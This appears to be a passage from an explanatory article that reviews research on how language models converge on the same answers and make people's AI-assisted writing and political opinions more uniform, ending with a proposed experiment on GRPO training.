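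Oak made up 95 percent of the trees named. The top answer made up at least 80 percent of responses in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58 percent in the median category. When the request was for any word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity".

People's answers vary more than the models' do. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers American undergraduates had given in an earlier study. On average, the most common answer accounted for 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students'. Only 31 percent of the students named oak. The procedures differed, since the students listed as many examples as they could. The students were also a narrow group, surveyed around 2004, and a broader population would probably vary more.

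If a user asked three randomly chosen models for a tree, all three would say oak about 86 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for three of the students. In the median category, all three models would give the top answer only about 20 percent of the time, so asking a second or third model often produces a new answer. However, the alternatives also tend to be the same. Mustard made up 91 percent of the condiment answers other than ketchup. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, 78 percent of the answers were durian or rambutan.

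Switching between the big laboratories' models makes little difference on average to the views a user meets. Parikh scored each model by how unexpected its answers were, given the answers of all the other models. The score is in bits, and each extra bit means the answers were half as likely.

| Models | Average score |
|---|---|
| American frontier laboratories | 1.54 |
| Chinese laboratories | 1.59 |
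| Small open models | 2.33 |
| Models tuned by communities or to play personas | 2.50 |

Two models from one company can differ more than that. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.19 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. Turning off written reasoning raised the average for the 25 models that allowed it from 1.54 bits with their usual settings to 2.10.

The census shows that models can agree far more than people do, even when hundreds of answers are equally correct and none is safer than another. But naming a tree doesn't require an opinion, so the census can't show how often models share a stance on the car ban.

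### Chatbots compared with web search

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Copenhagen, compared the range of claims people could find by asking a chatbot with the range they could find through a search engine. The study tested 27 systems on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, free speech, the Falklands War and K-pop. It gave each system 200 differently worded requests per topic, based on prompts from real users, and collected 1.7 million responses in total.

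Llama 3.1 70B then split the responses into about 70 million claims, working through three sentences at a time. A classifier compared each claim with the six most similar ones and grouped two claims only if each implied the other. This test separates the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory from its denial, although the two have an embedding similarity of 0.94.

The diversity score is the effective number of these groups. A sample of fixed size misses more rare claims from a varied system than from a repetitive one, which would make the two look more alike. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated what share of each system's full range of claims its sample had captured, and shrank the samples until the shares were equal.

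GPT-5 had the highest score of any system, with an average of 2,621 effective claims per topic. The web pages had 3,110, or 18.7 percent more. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as 18.7 percent less varied, but GPT-5's average is about 16 percent lower than the web pages'. The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample had at most 40 pages per topic and captured less of its full range than the models' samples did.

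Between late 2022 and 2025, diversity rose in every model family except Qwen, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains over their predecessors. When Wright and colleagues applied the embedding measure from *Artificial Hivemind* to the same responses, most of this improvement disappeared. Researchers using only embeddings could therefore have concluded that little had changed.

Letting a model draw on web pages also helped, adding about 657 effective claims to an average of 940. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, possibly because they memorize more. Wright and colleagues also compared the claims with Wikipedia articles about eight countries. For five of them, the models' claims matched the English article significantly better than the local-language one, and no country showed the reverse. A reader who asks in English about a Brazilian or Korean event may therefore miss what people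 there consider important about it.

These figures describe the claims available to a population. Most people would not read 40 web pages on K-pop or ask about it in 200 ways, and someone who reads only the first search result may see fewer claims than a chatbot's answer contains. Some of the topics are contested, but a range of claims is not the same as a range of viewpoints, because two people with opposite opinions on nuclear weapons might accept most of the same claims. The newest system tested dates from August 2025.

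### What people write with a model's help

Narrow answers have a wider effect if people use them in their own work. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. About a third worked alone, and the rest could ask GPT-4 for either one starting idea or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

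Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might develop the story into a book. The least creative writers gained the most. But the stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale of embedding similarity, access to one idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the others, about a tenth of the full range among the stories people wrote alone.

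The loss seems to depend on which ideas the model offers. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the experiment with ideas from a varied set of AI personas and found no significant rise in similarity. The study had only 97 stories, a third as many as the original, but its estimates of the change in similarity were slightly below zero, and chance alone would not easily explain the difference from the original result.

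*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) comes closest to testing the effect of training. Participants wrote argumentative essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, the version tuned on human feedback. InstructGPT made different people's essays significantly more alike, but GPT-3 did not. This was mainly due to the text InstructGPT contributed, since the parts people wrote themselves were no less varied. InstructGPT's tuning included supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

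De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that work done with AI was more similar by a pooled 0.334 standard deviations. If both groups' similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a score from work done with AI would be higher than one from work done without it about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if AI had no effect. An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a larger loss of diversity, 0.863 standard deviations, but it had only six effect sizes.

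The effect was stronger when people solved a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they did open exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, also reports from the same analysis that published essays and artworks became slightly more uniform after AI tools spread, and that people who had used AI kept producing more similar work on later tasks without it. Both results rest on a small number of studies. De Rooij and Biskjaer told Dolan that their findings don't show a loss of creativity, because each person's work can improve while becoming more like other people's.

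*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that product ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less diverse than people's in all five datasets it examined. The differences ranged from 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations, so their size must depend heavily on the task or on how researchers measure similarity.

### Political opinions in AI-assisted writing

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to respond to three political propositions each by rating their agreement, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on one of these, and the participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

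The writers edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63 percent of the time. A separate group of 10,017 people rated both kinds of paragraph without knowing which was which. On 22 of 29 attributes, their ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs varied significantly less. For example, the standard deviation of the writers' perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5 on a 100-point scale, mainly because AI made hesitant writers sound much more confident.

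But the writers' political opinions seemed 4.5 points more extreme when they wrote with AI. Readers of such texts could therefore see a narrower range of tones and levels of confidence, yet think people disagree more sharply than they do.

Changing provider wouldn't have helped much here either, because no two of the three models had significant effects in opposite directions. Giving the model the writer's own paragraph rather than only a numerical rating reduced the average distortion from 10.5 points to about 5 to 6. Warning writers about the distortions had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred the AI text, and instructing the model to preserve their stance didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration. Reward models trained on the readers' ratings did reduce it, but users then liked the text less, so a developer who trained only on users' preferences would have no reason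 to use those reward models.

A model's habits can also reach people who never use a model. Someone who reads newspaper letters or neighbours' comments about the car ban may be reading text that the same few models wrote.

### Whether writers' own views change

A model can also influence which topics people think of. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about the effects of social media on society. Some people wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3-based autocomplete tool that the researchers had prompted to be either positive or critical. The median participant with the tool took a quarter of their essay from its suggestions.

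The positive tool often suggested global connection, and the critical one often suggested addiction and bullying. The essays shifted in the same directions and covered a narrower range of topics than essays people wrote alone. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the essay covered it were four times as high. For a topic that 20 percent of writers would otherwise mention, that would raise the share to 50 percent. In the text that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise the share from 20 to 29 percent.

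The second figure is some evidence that suggestions influence more than the text people accept, whereas Padmakumar and He found no change in what their participants wrote themselves. However, the two studies measured different things, and GPT-3 was not prompted to take a side in the earlier one. The odds are also only correlations, because the tool responded to what people had already typed. An interest in addiction could have led both to suggestions about addiction and to more writing about it. The differences between the positive and critical groups are stronger evidence of influence.

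One of 19 other participants interviewed said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the tool's suggestions. If the tool suggested the same topics to everyone, each essay could cover more while the essays as a group became more alike.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on the social media study, was also part of a team that measured people's attitudes after they had finished writing. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. The autocomplete tool was again deliberately biased. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who used it ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who didn't.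 This included participants who accepted none of its suggestions. About three quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

The tool also influenced people more than its suggestions did as static text, so part of the effect seems to come from writing with the suggestions. Warning people before or after the task did not reduce the effect.

An ordinary chatbot might have a much smaller effect, since developers usually try to keep it from taking sides. The survey also came right after the writing task, so it can't show how long the change lasts. But if millions of people used an assistant with the same slight slant, small changes in their views would point the same way and so wouldn't cancel out.

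### Reasons the effect may be smaller, or welcome

People in these experiments often got something they valued. When Röttger and colleagues' participants preferred the AI paragraph, they said just over half the time that it reflected their opinion better than their own did. Some people may not express an uncommon view because they find it hard to put into words. Help with writing could bring such views into public debate, even if it makes them sound more like everyone else's.

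Most people also have other sources. Someone who asks a chatbot about the car ban may also read a local newspaper, talk to shopkeepers and attend a public meeting. The gap that Wright and colleagues found would then affect only part of what that person learns. It would matter most to people who use a chatbot instead of searching and read nothing else. None of these experiments tracked participants' other sources, so they can't show how many people do this.

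Personalization could narrow or widen the range of views each user sees. A chatbot that knew one user drove to work and another cycled might give them different arguments about the ban. That would increase the spread of answers across users, but each could see less of the other side. The chatbot could instead use the same information to offer each user the arguments they were least likely to have met. Measured diversity across all users could rise in both cases, so researchers would also have to look at what each user sees. The social media experiment gives some reason for concern, because tools with opposite slants led people to write about different topics.

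Finally, some answers converge because they contain fewer false claims, which lowers a diversity score but leaves readers better informed. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity should be considered alongside accuracy and relevance. Part of the gap between GPT-5 and web search could be errors that GPT-5 leaves out, but the study did not check how many of the claims were true. This defense of convergence does not apply when answers omit a defensible value judgment.

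### From a training method to a reader's opinions

Researchers have directly measured several steps in this chain. Different models often give the same answers, people's work becomes somewhat more alike when they use AI, and a deliberately slanted assistant can shift its users' views. The claim that ordinary chatbots' narrow default answers reduce the range of opinions in a society is still an inference. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) goes further and describes a feedback loop in which people absorb the models' common patterns and repeat them in their own writing. There are hints that uniformity persists after people stop using AI, which is consistent with such a loop, but they come from too few studies to establish it.

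None of the studies of people isolates group-sampled reinforcement learning. Most used finished products, whose makers had combined several kinds of training, and the older ones used models that predate GRPO. Parikh's census includes a comparison between training stages, but it measures models' answers, not their effect on people. The share of answers from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 model that matched the most common answer across the 105 models changed as follows:

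| Stage | Share matching the most common answer |
|---|---|
| Base model | 23% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54% |
| After DPO | 58% |
| After RL | 57% |

As in the study by Karouzos and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the change. Part of that change may come from learning to answer the question, because the base model already favored many of the same answers. One-word requests are also weak evidence about RL that rewards a judge's taste in longer answers.

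Researchers could use Padmakumar and He's design to test the missing link between GRPO training and users' views. One group would write essays on contested questions with a model saved just before a GRPO run with a judged reward, a second would use the same model saved just after the run, and a third would write alone. Researchers could then compare the range of stances in the essays and ask the writers for their own views again some weeks later. A fourth group would use a version trained for the same number of steps with a reward that doesn't favor any stance or style, which would help separate the effect of the judge's preferences from that of further training.
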